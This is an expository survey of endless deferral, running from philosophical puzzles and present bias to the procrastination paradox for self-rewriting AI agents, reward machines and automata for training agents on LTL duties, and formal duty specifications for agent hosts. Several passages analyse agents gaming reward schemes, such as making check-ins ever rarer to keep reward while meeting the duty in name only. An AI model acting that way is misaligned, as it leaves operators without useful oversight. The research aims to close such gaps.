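This result depends on the assumptions that the wine keeps improving without end and that never drinking it is far worse than drinking it very late. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) studies the general pattern, in which a series of choices that each look reasonable leads towards a "limit choice" much worse than the series suggests.

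Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a bleaker version of the puzzle. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. He accepts, and the next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He accepts every such offer and so spends eternity in Hell. His mistake, they argue, is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The wine's owner makes a similar mistake, since tomorrow's better glass is worth waiting for only if the owner will drink it.

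Considering later choices does not always help, as their next puzzle shows. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve decides whether to take each one in turn. Above all she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. She loses the Garden only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any single piece is better for her whatever she does about the others, because one more does no harm if she takes finitely many others, and she loses the Garden anyway if she takes infinitely many. So she takes them all and loses the Garden.

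If Eve could decide about all the pieces at once, she could choose to take a large finite number of them. But if she decides piece by piece, and is sure that no choice influences the later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They think her trouble is that she can't bind herself to a plan.

One of their footnotes in effect describes a recurrence obligation. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. In temporal logic his task is `GF one`, the same form as the migration's check-in duty. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time and always says "0". Arntzenius and colleagues fault him only if he could have formed an intention at the start that made "1" more likely.

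The remedy for all these agents is a commitment made in advance, such as a fixed date for opening the bottle. No date is best, but if the wine's value has a ceiling, a late date is good enough. An owner who commits to day 100 gets 0.99, and no other plan could gain even 0.01 more. If the wine were instead worth t on day t, every date would fall short of some later one by as much as you like, and the choice of date would be arbitrary. (A steady discount on the future would bring back a best date. At 10% a day, that wine is best on days 9 and 10, which tie.)

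The commitment also has to be firm. Eve might resolve to take a million pieces and no more, but once she has them, taking the next piece is again better than leaving it. Even if she has only an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she is almost certain to take infinitely many.

An owner who has no binding date never drinks the wine, and philosophers disagree about whether such agents are rational. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that a decision rule is not at fault if it ruins only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Bartha and colleagues note that such agents are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money, even though the agents' preferences have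 no obvious defect.

### Present bias

The economist George Akerlof had to send a box of clothes from India to his colleague Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. Each morning for more than eight months, he decided "that the next morning would be the day" (quoted in The New Yorker). He finally added the clothes to another friend's shipment. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) attributes such behaviour to giving too much weight to the immediate burden of acting. The small losses from each day's delay then add up.

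O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, analyse this idea with a simple formula. If u₀ is a person's wellbeing today, u₁ tomorrow and so on, the person maximises

`u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)`

The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which treats each day's delay alike. The factor β is the present bias. If β is less than 1, everything in the future counts for less than it would if it happened now. They set δ to 1 to isolate this effect.

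The bias makes people change their minds. In February, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. With β = 0.5, the two options feel like 3.5 and 4 hours. On 1 April, the seven hours feel like seven because they are immediate, but the eight hours on 15 April still feel like four, so the person puts the work off.

Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort on whichever day a person does it, and each day of delay adds 0.1 units of effort the next day. Doing the task today takes 1 unit, and doing it tomorrow takes 1.1 in total. With β = 0.5, tomorrow's 1.1 units feel like 0.55, so the person waits. They face the same choice every morning after that and keep waiting. After thirty days, they have spent 3 units of effort on the delay and still have the whole task to do. A much weaker bias has the same effect, since with β = 0.9 tomorrow's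 effort feels like 0.99, which is still less than 1.

Endless delay also requires people to mispredict their own behavior. Each morning the person compares acting today with acting tomorrow, and believes that they will act tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such people naive. The professor in Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* has a similar problem. He puts off an overdue phone call to play a computer game because a few hours' delay hardly matters, and in the afternoon the same reasoning applies. His plan to play now and call later depends on his later self, who has the same preferences.

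O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they have the same bias but predict their own behaviour correctly. In the example, a ten-day wait would cost 2 units, which feels like 1, so it is no better than acting now. A sophisticated person who expects to delay that long therefore acts at once, and never waits more than nine days, whereas a naive person with the same preferences never acts.

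O'Donoghue and Rabin's own example has a deadline. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. The naive and sophisticated people with present bias (β = 0.5) compare the cost of writing now with half the cost of writing on the later date when they would otherwise expect to do it.

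| Saturday | Cost now | Naive person's alternative | Naive choice | Sophisticated person's alternative | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, next week | waits | 2.5, next week | waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4, next week | waits | 6.5, in two weeks | writes the report |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5, next week | waits | | |
| 4 | 13 | none | writes the report | | |

On the second Saturday, the sophisticated person knows that they would put the task off again on the third, so the real alternative to acting now is waiting until the last Saturday, when the task requires the greatest sacrifice.

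Foresight can also do harm. Suppose the same person has a single free ticket for one of the four films, so the reward is immediate and waiting leads to a better film. The naive person waits until the third week and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, and so sees no point on the second Saturday in holding out for the best film. The same reasoning applies a week earlier, so they use the ticket on the first and worst film.

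Critics have questioned whether procrastination needs a special bias. Akerlof challenged the standard economic view that people are rational but make mistakes because information is costly. Anderson and Block (1995), in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, reject his account and call the prominence of present costs irrelevant. *Read This Paper Later* tests how much procrastination ordinary, consistent discounting can explain. Such discounting reproduces the main patterns, but it produces serious delay only under extreme assumptions, such as a very high rate of impatience, and it cannot explain delay that people themselves don't want. This favours present bias as an explanation of Akerlof's eight-month delay in sending the box, since he wanted to send it all along.

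The remedy depends on whether the person foresees the delay. Sophisticated people will accept a commitment that limits their later choices. Naive people expect to act tomorrow anyway and see no need for one, so someone else has to impose the deadline. An early deadline works better here, whereas a late one was better for the wine. A penalty for waiting can also be smaller if it is charged immediately. With β = 0.5, an extra charge of 0.45 today is enough to stop the person from waiting, but a charge that falls tomorrow has to be 0.9. Heath and Anderson argue more generally in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2009) that people rely on social supports to keep procrastination in check.

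### The procrastination paradox

An agent can postpone forever even if it has no bias and gains nothing by waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this "procrastination paradox" in 2013. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents it as part of a problem about AI systems that rewrite their own code and have to decide whether to trust their next version.

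Their agent's only goal is to press a certain button at some time, no matter when (`F press` in temporal logic). By default the agent presses the button now. It waits only if it has a proof that it will press the button later, which would make waiting at least as good. Let Bₙ mean "the agent presses the button at step n or later". At step 1 the agent can reason as follows.

1. At step 2 the same program will be running. It will either press the button or have a proof of B₃.
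2. If it presses the button, B₂ is true.
3. If it has a proof of B₃, then B₃ is true, and therefore B₂ is true as well.
4. Either way B₂ is true, so it is fine to wait.

The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button, and everything it proved about pressing it later is false. Requiring the agent to act now when acting and waiting seem equally good does not solve this if the agent has something else useful to do first, because waiting then looks strictly better.

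The error is in the third step, which moves from "there is a proof" to "it is true". Let T be the agent's system of axioms and rules, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent needs T to contain the principle that whatever T proves is true, written □φ → φ. Löb's theorem (1955) shows why this is dangerous. If T is strong enough for basic arithmetic and proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T already proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence.

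1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L → φ". A standard method in logic makes this possible.
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ. T also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can carry out. Putting the two together, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with the previous step, this gives □L → φ.
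4. But that is just L, so T has proved L, and therefore it also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is B₂, the agent can prove that it will press the button later just by trusting its own proofs, whether or not it ever presses it. If φ is "0 = 1", T proves a contradiction, so a system that fully trusts itself is inconsistent and proves every statement.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not have this problem, assuming that ZFC is consistent. ZFC does not contain the principle, so the third step of the argument fails and the agent presses the button. But without the principle, the agent also cannot approve harmless changes to its own code, because it cannot show that a successor using ZFC will prove only true things. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. A self-improving agent needs enough trust in its successors to approve such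 changes, but not so much that the paradox returns.

They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment by formal logic. They argue that the paradox is still relevant more widely because the informal argument only requires an agent to have enough trust in its successor's reasoning, and because a system by Paul Christiano and others that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into almost the same paradox. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, has also said that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. The paradox is therefore a warning about one pattern of reasoning, but it isn't evidence that any existing system reasons this way.

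One remedy is to limit how many successors can be trusted in a row. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC as T₀ and let each system Tₙ₊₁ add the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. If each wait hands the button to a successor with the next weaker system, the agent can wait at most seven times before it reaches T₀ and presses the button. But it can also justify only seven rewrites of its code, which Fallenstein and Soares consider unsatisfactory.

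Another remedy is to have the agent trust its successors' proofs of only some kinds of claim. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs an endless series of systems, each of which can prove that the next is consistent. A proof of consistency is enough to trust the next system's proofs of claims such as "at every time, the world has not been destroyed". If such a claim were false, it would fail at a particular time, and a finite computation could show the failure. The next system would then prove that the claim is false, so if it had also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent.

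The argument does not work for "at some time, the agent presses the button". If the agent never presses it, no finite computation can show this, so a system can keep proving the false claim without contradicting itself. An earlier series of systems, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, had this defect. Fallenstein notes that these systems are consistent but prove some false statements, and *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems, reports that an agent built on this scheme puts off its goal forever. Limited trust therefore covers prohibitions but not open-ended duties, for much the same reason that a monitor can detect violations of only the former.

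A deadline changes this, because a finite computation can refute "the agent presses the button by step 1,000". Limited trust then covers the duty, and the agent can safely wait only while a successor still has time to act. The deadline does not help an agent that fully trusts its own proofs, because its system proves every statement, including that it is fine to wait at step 1,000.

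## Proofs about training: rewards for eventual and repeated duties

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. To train an agent to meet a duty such as `F report`, a designer must choose rewards so that the behaviour that earns the most is also the behaviour most likely to meet the duty. This is easy for some duties, but researchers have proved that whole families of reward schemes fail for others.

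### Reward machines

The theory models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, and gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The learner doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to try actions and see what happens.

In the simplest setting, rewards have no memory, so the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that such rewards cannot express every duty. Suppose an operator wants exactly one report, and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. If every report earns a reward of 1, the agent learns to send one report after another. An agent that reports once and then waits forever has the same average as an agent that only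 waits, because one step does not change an endless average. The paper makes this argument with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once.

A reward machine supplies the memory. As Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it, this is a finite-state machine that specifies the reward and can express loops, sequences and conditions. Formally, it consists of

- a finite set U of machine states,
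- an initial state u₀ in U,
- a function δᵤ that gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest event, and
- a function δᵣ that gives the reward from the same two inputs.

A machine for the migration needs three states.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | `task` | task pending | 0 |
| idle | anything else | idle | 0 |
| task pending | `report` | reported | 1 |
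| task pending | anything else | task pending | 0 |
| reported | anything | reported | 0 |

The machine rewards only the first report after the assignment, so unrequested and repeated reports earn nothing. If more tasks may follow, the designer can let a new `task` move the machine from "reported" back to "task pending". The machine rewards false reports as much as true ones unless the designer makes `report` count only when a script has confirmed it.

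Standard learning algorithms need the reward to depend only on the current state and what happens next. Q-learning, for example, estimates how much future reward each action is worth in each state. The state of the two servers alone does not determine the reward. Once the copy is complete, sending a report earns 1 if the task is still pending and 0 if the agent has already reported, even though the servers are in the same state in both cases.

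The solution is to run the machine together with the environment and treat each pair, such as (copy complete, task pending), as a single state. This combination is called the product. The reward now depends only on the combined state and the step the agent takes from it, so ordinary algorithms work. The learner can run the product without knowing any probabilities, by taking one step in the real environment and then updating the machine.

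### What discounting does to a duty

Most reinforcement learning multiplies a reward received at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. Discounting is mainly a mathematical convenience that keeps the total reward finite on an endless run, but it also makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

We can compare two policies using the machine above with γ = 0.99. The hasty policy reports at step 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reports, perhaps because its shortcut sometimes locks it out of the server. The careful policy always reports, but only at step 200.

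| | Hasty policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying `F report` | 0.9 | 1 |
| Discounted reward | 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 | 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 |
| Undiscounted reward | 0.9 | 1 |

The careful policy is better at meeting the duty, but the hasty one earns about six times as much discounted reward. A policy certain to report would have to do so by step 20 to earn more than the hasty one.

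Someone who wants the report quickly may be happy with this, but then the discount factor should reflect how much the delay actually matters. A larger factor also helps in this example, since the careful policy scores higher once the factor is above about 0.9995. But if the careful policy took 2,000 steps instead of 200, the factor would have to be above about 0.99994, and the learner has no advance information about how long a reliable method will take.

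Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward machine avoids this problem in every environment. Roughly, their proof gives the agent a choice between a quick method that almost always succeeds and waiting for a server that has a tiny chance of coming back at each step. Waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1. But discounted reward depends almost entirely on the early steps, when a server that rarely comes back looks just like one that never does. Any sensible scheme must score the quick method well above waiting for a server that never comes back, so it also scores the quick method above waiting for one that rarely does, even though waiting for that server is more reliable.

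The result holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history, and the proof also adapts to prohibitions. But the result requires that some actions have random outcomes. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every action has a fixed outcome, to ensure that the policy with the most reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. Each method then either always works or never does, so discounting only makes the agent choose the fastest one that works.

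Without a discount, every finite delay earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to report today. If it can always report later, reporting now is worth 1, and so is waiting one step and then reporting. An agent that picks any action of maximal value may wait at every step and earn nothing, much like the agent in the procrastination paradox. With γ = 0.99, waiting one step would be worth only 0.99, so the agent would report now. Discounting therefore prevents indefinite deferral, but it also makes the agent hurry.

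### Paying an average instead

Another way to score an endless run is by its long-run average reward per step. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 0 until the agent reports, and then 1 at every step forever. A run with a report averages 1, however late the report comes, and a run without one averages 0, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of reporting. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for every duty to reach some state eventually, and that a machine that gives 1 until a violation and 0 afterwards works for prohibitions.

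The difficulty is that the average is a limit. For the two policies above, the limits are correctly 0.9 and 1. But if training compares the averages after 1,000 steps, the hasty policy scores 0.89 and the careful one only 0.80. The careful policy doesn't have the higher average until after step 1,910.

### Büchi automata for endless duties

The check-in duty, `GF check_in`, is never complete, so there is no point of completion at which a machine could start giving reward. Theorists describe such duties with automata that read infinite traces, most commonly Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, and some of its transitions are marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite trace if it can read the trace in a way that takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

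The automaton for `GF check_in` has one state with two loops. It takes the accepting loop when the agent checks in and the other loop on every other event. The automaton for the general report duty, `G(task → F report)`, has two states.

| State | Event | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | `task` | report owed | no |
| nothing owed | anything else | nothing owed | yes |
| report owed | `report` | nothing owed | yes |
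| report owed | anything else | report owed | no |

If a report never comes, the automaton stays in "report owed" and takes no more accepting transitions, so it rejects the trace. If jobs stop coming and nothing is owed, it takes an accepting transition at every step. These two states match the two formulas that formula progression alternates between.

A program can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. Büchi automata can express all requirements called omega-regular, including some that LTL can't express. For some formulas, the automaton's next step can depend on a guess. For example, `FG sandbox` means that from some point on, the agent stays in the sandbox forever, and its automaton requires a guess about when the agent has left the sandbox for the last time. In training, the learner makes these guesses as extra actions. This works only with automata whose guesses never require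 knowledge of the future, but every omega-regular requirement has such an automaton.

The usual method is to translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, and attach rewards to the product, which is the hard step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) summarises this method.

### How rewards for accepting transitions go wrong

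The check-in duty requires only that the check-ins never stop. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that how often the agent collects reward is not what matters for such objectives. But the obvious scheme gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, which here means every check-in, so the agent earns the most reward by doing nothing but checking in.

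The scheme can also favour a less reliable policy. Suppose one policy installs a script that checks in at every step, but the installation has a 50% chance of permanently breaking the message channel. Another policy reliably checks in by hand every ten steps. The first policy has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.1, but it meets the duty with probability 0.5, while the second meets it with probability 1.

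A less strict machine could give a reward of 1 at every step where the last check-in was at most ten steps ago. The reliable policy would then score 1. But a policy that reliably checks in every 1,000 steps would score only about 0.01, below the risky script. The designer could extend the allowance to 1,000 steps, but then a still slower policy would have the same problem. Any machine with finitely many states can count only up to a fixed limit. Alur and colleagues use this limit to prove that no reward machine works for `GF check_in` in every environment if it reads only the propositions, such as `check_in`, and scores policies by their long-run average reward.

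Rewarding the agent for being in a part of the product where it can keep meeting the duty can also give a perfect score to an agent that never meets it. Suppose the agent moves between two states, "working" and "checking in", and can stay in "working" indefinitely. It can meet the duty from either state, so it would earn the full reward in both, even if it worked forever and never checked in.

### The 2024 translation to average reward

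*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves the problem with a reward machine that also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions. Alur and colleagues had left this case open, and their negative result does not cover such machines.

Assume first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The construction has three steps.

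1. Form the product of the environment and the automaton.
2. Find minimal accepting loops. Such a loop is a set of product states with one prescribed action for each state. If the agent follows the prescriptions, it never leaves the set, keeps returning to every state in it, and so meets the duty for ever.
3. Pay 1 at each step while the agent is in one of the chosen loops and follows its prescriptions. If it ever departs from them, pay nothing from then on.

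In the two-state example, the prescriptions are to check in whenever the agent is working and to go back to work after each check-in. An agent that alternates receives an average reward of 1, and one that only works receives 0. The frequency of check-ins in a loop no longer matters. If the environment forces 1,000 steps between check-ins, each of those steps still gives a reward of 1.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records those that have occurred and recalculates the loops whenever a new one occurs. This makes the machine exponentially large. The main theorem is that any policy with the highest possible average reward also has the highest possible probability of meeting the duty. Policies that are close to optimal for the reward are at least as close to optimal for the duty.

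An agent can fully meet the duty and still earn almost no reward. In the two-state example, this happens to an agent that repeatedly works for nine steps and then checks in, because it departs from the prescriptions. The guarantee covers only policies near the top of the reward scale, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent neglects its duty.

The same work gives an algorithm for learning these policies. In round k, the algorithm solves an ordinary discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, allowing an error of 1/k and a 1/k² chance of failure. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. However, there is no bound on when that round comes, so the designer can never be sure that the current policy is good. Similarly, a monitor that has not yet seen a report can never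 be sure that `F report` has been violated.

### Duties that survive any beginning

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learns during one endless run, without restarts. It considers only absolute liveness properties, which are those that some trace satisfies and that still hold when any finite prefix is added to a satisfying trace. In LTL, a formula φ expresses such a property if it is satisfiable and equivalent to Fφ.

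The check-in duty qualifies because a trace with infinitely many check-ins still has infinitely many after any number of silent steps are added at the front. `F report` also qualifies, because adding events at the front cannot remove a later report.

The general report duty, `G(task → F report)`, does not qualify. A trace in which the operator assigns nothing and the agent never reports satisfies the duty, but adding a single `task` at the front produces a trace that violates it, because that task never gets a report. The duty is still a liveness property in the ordinary sense.

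Kazemi and colleagues point out that Fφ is an absolute liveness property for any satisfiable φ, so one could train on Fφ instead of φ. For the report duty this would be too weak, because `FG(task → F report)` only requires that from some point on every job gets a report. An agent that receives one job, never reports on it and never gets another satisfies the formula, which is the failure the migration's operator fears. Training on `F report` for each job separately is safer.

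Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. It also lets the agent reset the automaton to its initial state at any time, for a penalty. The reset is needed because their learning algorithm requires every state of the product to be reachable from every other, and some automata break this condition. For "either the agent eventually stays in the sandbox for ever, or it eventually stays out for ever", the automaton has to commit to one alternative and can't then switch to the other without a reset. Resetting also erases the automaton's record of the trace so far, which is harmless for an absolute liveness property because whether a trace satisfies it never depends on how the trace begins. If the penalty is large enough, the best policies reset only finitely often, and the algorithm converges to a policy with the highest possible probability of meeting the duty. The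 penalty required depends on the environment.

A reward of 1 per accepting transition failed for the risky script, but it works here because Kazemi and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Nothing the agent does is then irreversible, so no shortcut can break the channel for ever. In such an environment, the highest achievable probability of meeting an absolute liveness duty is either 0 or 1, so there is no trade-off between frequency and reliability. The migration does not fit this assumption, because an agent that deletes the only copy of a table cannot get it back.

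### Duties first, rewards second

An operator usually wants the agent to do useful work as well as meet its duties. Kazemi and colleagues consider an agent that must keep returning to one state for ever, `GF a`, but earns reward only in another. In the migration, the agent would have to keep checking in but earn reward only for copying. If it works for k steps between check-ins, its average reward in their example is k/(k + 2), which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.98 for k = 98. As with the EverBetter Wine, waiting longer always earns more, but an agent that waits for ever fails its duty.

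Unlike the wine's owner, the agent can make each interval longer than the one before, and so check in infinitely often while its average reward approaches 1. This meets the duty without lowering its long-run average reward, but the check-ins become too rare to be useful to the operator. Combining a reward for work with a recurrence duty that sets no time limit can be expected to push an agent toward this behavior, which is another reason to specify a maximum interval in the requirement.

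For this case, Kazemi and colleagues propose a reward machine that has a small probability of switching to a second mode at each step. In that mode, the agent loses reward at every step until it takes an accepting transition. The agent therefore spends most of its time on its other work but can't neglect the duty for long. With suitable settings, the resulting policy meets the duty as reliably as possible and comes as close as the designer likes to the best average reward.

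*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines a Büchi automaton with discounted rewards. The agent first maximises the probability of taking accepting transitions for ever, and only then the discounted reward. In the paper's example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and an electrical wire blocks the direct path between two of them. The robot can take a long detour or try to fix the wire. Trying to fix it disables the robot with probability 1/5, but success shortens every later round. With a discounted reward for each completed round, fixing the wire can score higher, because the shorter rounds make up for the risk. When the robot must first maximise the probability of patrolling for ever, it learns to take the detour.

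Hahn and colleagues compare this ordering to the contract of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. The rewards correspond to the temptations, and the endless duty corresponds to the rope, a constraint that Eve lacked when she took the apple piece by piece.

An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so `F report` alone cannot express that an earlier report is better. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective and finds that discounted reward machines, LTL and average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot. It requires a formalism to rank all policies correctly, whereas the 2024 translation only has to pick out the best ones. The paper uses this stricter standard because training often stops short of the best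 policy, and it then helps if the reward still ranks the mediocre policies correctly. It concludes that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

### What finite experience cannot settle

Even a perfect translation into rewards does not establish how much experience the agent needs. The standard guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. Within a limited number of steps, the algorithm must produce a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

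Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula has such a guarantee exactly when it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps H after which its truth is always settled. "Check in at each of the first two steps" is finitary, but `F report` and `G ¬delete_unbacked` are not. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no such guarantee exists for simple duties and prohibitions.

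An example with two repair commands shows why. The new server is hung, and the agent can try command A or command B any number of times. Each attempt nearly always does nothing, but with a tiny probability p, one command restores the server and the other permanently wipes it. The agent doesn't know which is which. The best policy is to repeat the right command until it works, which succeeds with probability 1, while repeating the wrong one fails with probability 1.

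Until the agent has seen one of the commands take effect, it can only guess. The chance that it sees nothing in N tries is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Yang and colleagues derive from this that the number of tries must satisfy

`N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)`

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 tries if p is 0.01, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as you like, no fixed N is enough for every environment. You can't tell from any finite number of failures whether a command never works or works very rarely, but if it is retried forever, only a command that sometimes works will eventually succeed, with probability 1. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on problems of this kind and found that they needed many more samples as p fell.

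Prohibitions are no easier to learn than duties to act. An agent can't learn "Never wipe the server" in the same example, because until it has seen a wipe, it can't tell which command to avoid. A monitor only has to detect a violation when it happens, but an agent in training would have to learn in advance which actions eventually lead to one.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but an algorithm may still do well in most of the environments people care about. The theorems also assume a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, which poorly describes an LLM agent with a long prompt and a live server.

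### Ways round the limit

A deadline removes the problem for a single job. `F≤200 report` is finitary because its truth is settled after 200 steps. If the right repair command works once in a million tries, it has only a 0.02% chance of working within 200 steps, so guessing wrong lowers the chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points. But the deadline has to apply to the whole requirement. `G(task → F≤200 report)` is still not finitary on an endless run, because the operator may assign a new job at any time. To avoid this, the designer can train on one job at a time or cap the length of every run.

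Discounting works for a similar reason. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth less than 0.01 after step 458, so the agent can ignore nearly everything later and still be close to optimal. Efficient PAC algorithms for discounted rewards have existed for years, so some researchers have changed the logic instead of the reward. Yang and colleagues cite a discounted variant of LTL, as well as relaxed versions that approach ordinary LTL as an adjustable setting approaches a limit. They conjecture that the relaxed versions are learnable at any fixed setting. But discounting makes a problem learnable by making late events unimportant, which is also why it favoured the hasty policy over the careful one. Shao adds that it is unclear in practice how to choose the settings on which the theoretical guarantees depend.

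Knowing something about the environment also helps. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then an agent that has tried a command 4,603 times without effect can be 99% confident that the command does nothing. Yang and colleagues cite one algorithm that relies on such a minimum and another that relies on knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. A designer who has built a simulator can look these numbers up, but they are hard to justify for a live server that depends on other people's software.

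A more modest option is an algorithm that runs for whatever time is available, then returns a policy and a bound on how far that policy may be from the best one. Yang and colleagues describe such an algorithm for "eventually" duties. The bound is valid, but it can be as large as 1, which gives the designer no information about the policy.

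## Documents: what protocols and developers require of agents

Someone must write a duty down before anyone can monitor it or train an agent on it. For AI agents, researchers have written duties to act as formulas, protocol designers as rules for software, and AI companies as prose. Most of these duties are response obligations with no deadline. Check-in duties are rarer, and the protocols mostly leave the caller to keep asking.

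### Thirty properties for a host agent

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a "host agent" that takes requests from a user. Its LLM splits each request into sub-tasks, some of which depend on others. The host passes the sub-tasks to other agents or to tools, then combines the results. The paper lists 16 properties for the host and 14 for the lifecycle of a single sub-task.

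Most of the formulas use branching-time logic, which describes all the futures a system could have from a given state. Each operator has two letters. The first is A for "on every path" or E for "on some path", and the second is an LTL operator.

- AG p: p holds at every state on every path.
- AF p: every path eventually reaches a state where p holds.
- EF p: at least one path does.
- AX p: p holds in every possible next state.

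Here are five of the properties, with shortened names.

| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| Every user request eventually gets a response | `AG(request → AF response)` |
| Every invoked sub-task eventually yields a result | `AG(invoke → AF result)` |
| Every call to another agent eventually gets a response | `AG(agent_call → AF agent_response)` |
| Every call to a tool eventually gets a response | `AG(tool_call → AF tool_response)` |
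| Every created sub-task eventually ends as completed, in error or cancelled | `AG(created → AF(completed ∨ error ∨ cancelled))` |

A system satisfies `AG(p → AF q)` exactly when all its traces satisfy `G(p → Fq)`, so all five are response obligations. Half of the thirty properties have this form, but the paper lists only twelve of them under liveness. It lists the requirement that every request lead to a plan or a clarification under "completeness", and two properties about calls to agents and tools under "fairness".

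That label describes their role better than their form. The host depends on other systems to answer its calls, and the paper describes fairness as both a requirement and an assumption. If fairness is an assumption, the host is not at fault when a tool hangs, but if it is a requirement, the host must make sure that every call ends, for instance with a timeout, which Allegrini and colleagues count as an ending. Their wording for tools is stricter than their formula, because the wording says that calls eventually "succeed", while the formula requires only a response, which could be an error message.

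None of the thirty rules is a recurrence obligation, and none sets a deadline in minutes. A host that accepts the database migration at midnight and sends nothing until it responds at nine has broken no rule. The closest to a deadline are rules about the next state. For example, the next state of a failed sub-task with no fallback must be scheduled for a retry, in error or cancelled. This is a bounded response with a bound of one step, but a step in the model has no fixed length.

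In the sub-task rules, a single liveness property rules out endless retries. Suppose a copy command fails, the host schedules a retry, the retry fails, and this repeats forever. Each transition is legal. Of the fourteen sub-task properties, the loop violates only the last one in the table, which requires every sub-task to end.

Other properties cannot always be met because they leave out a necessary alternative outcome. One requires that a sub-task the host is dispatching eventually starts. If the user cancels the sub-task during dispatch, it never starts, because another property makes cancellation permanent.

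A larger problem arises when a sub-task fails permanently. Suppose the migration has three sub-tasks: backing up the database, copying it and comparing the two versions. If the backup ends in error, the host can never start the copy, because one safety property allows it to invoke a sub-task only after everything that sub-task depends on has been completed. Another allows the host to respond to the user only after it has invoked every sub-task, so it can never respond, even though the first property in the table requires it to. Unless the host rewrites its plan to leave out the copy, it cannot tell the operator that it is blocked without violating its specification.

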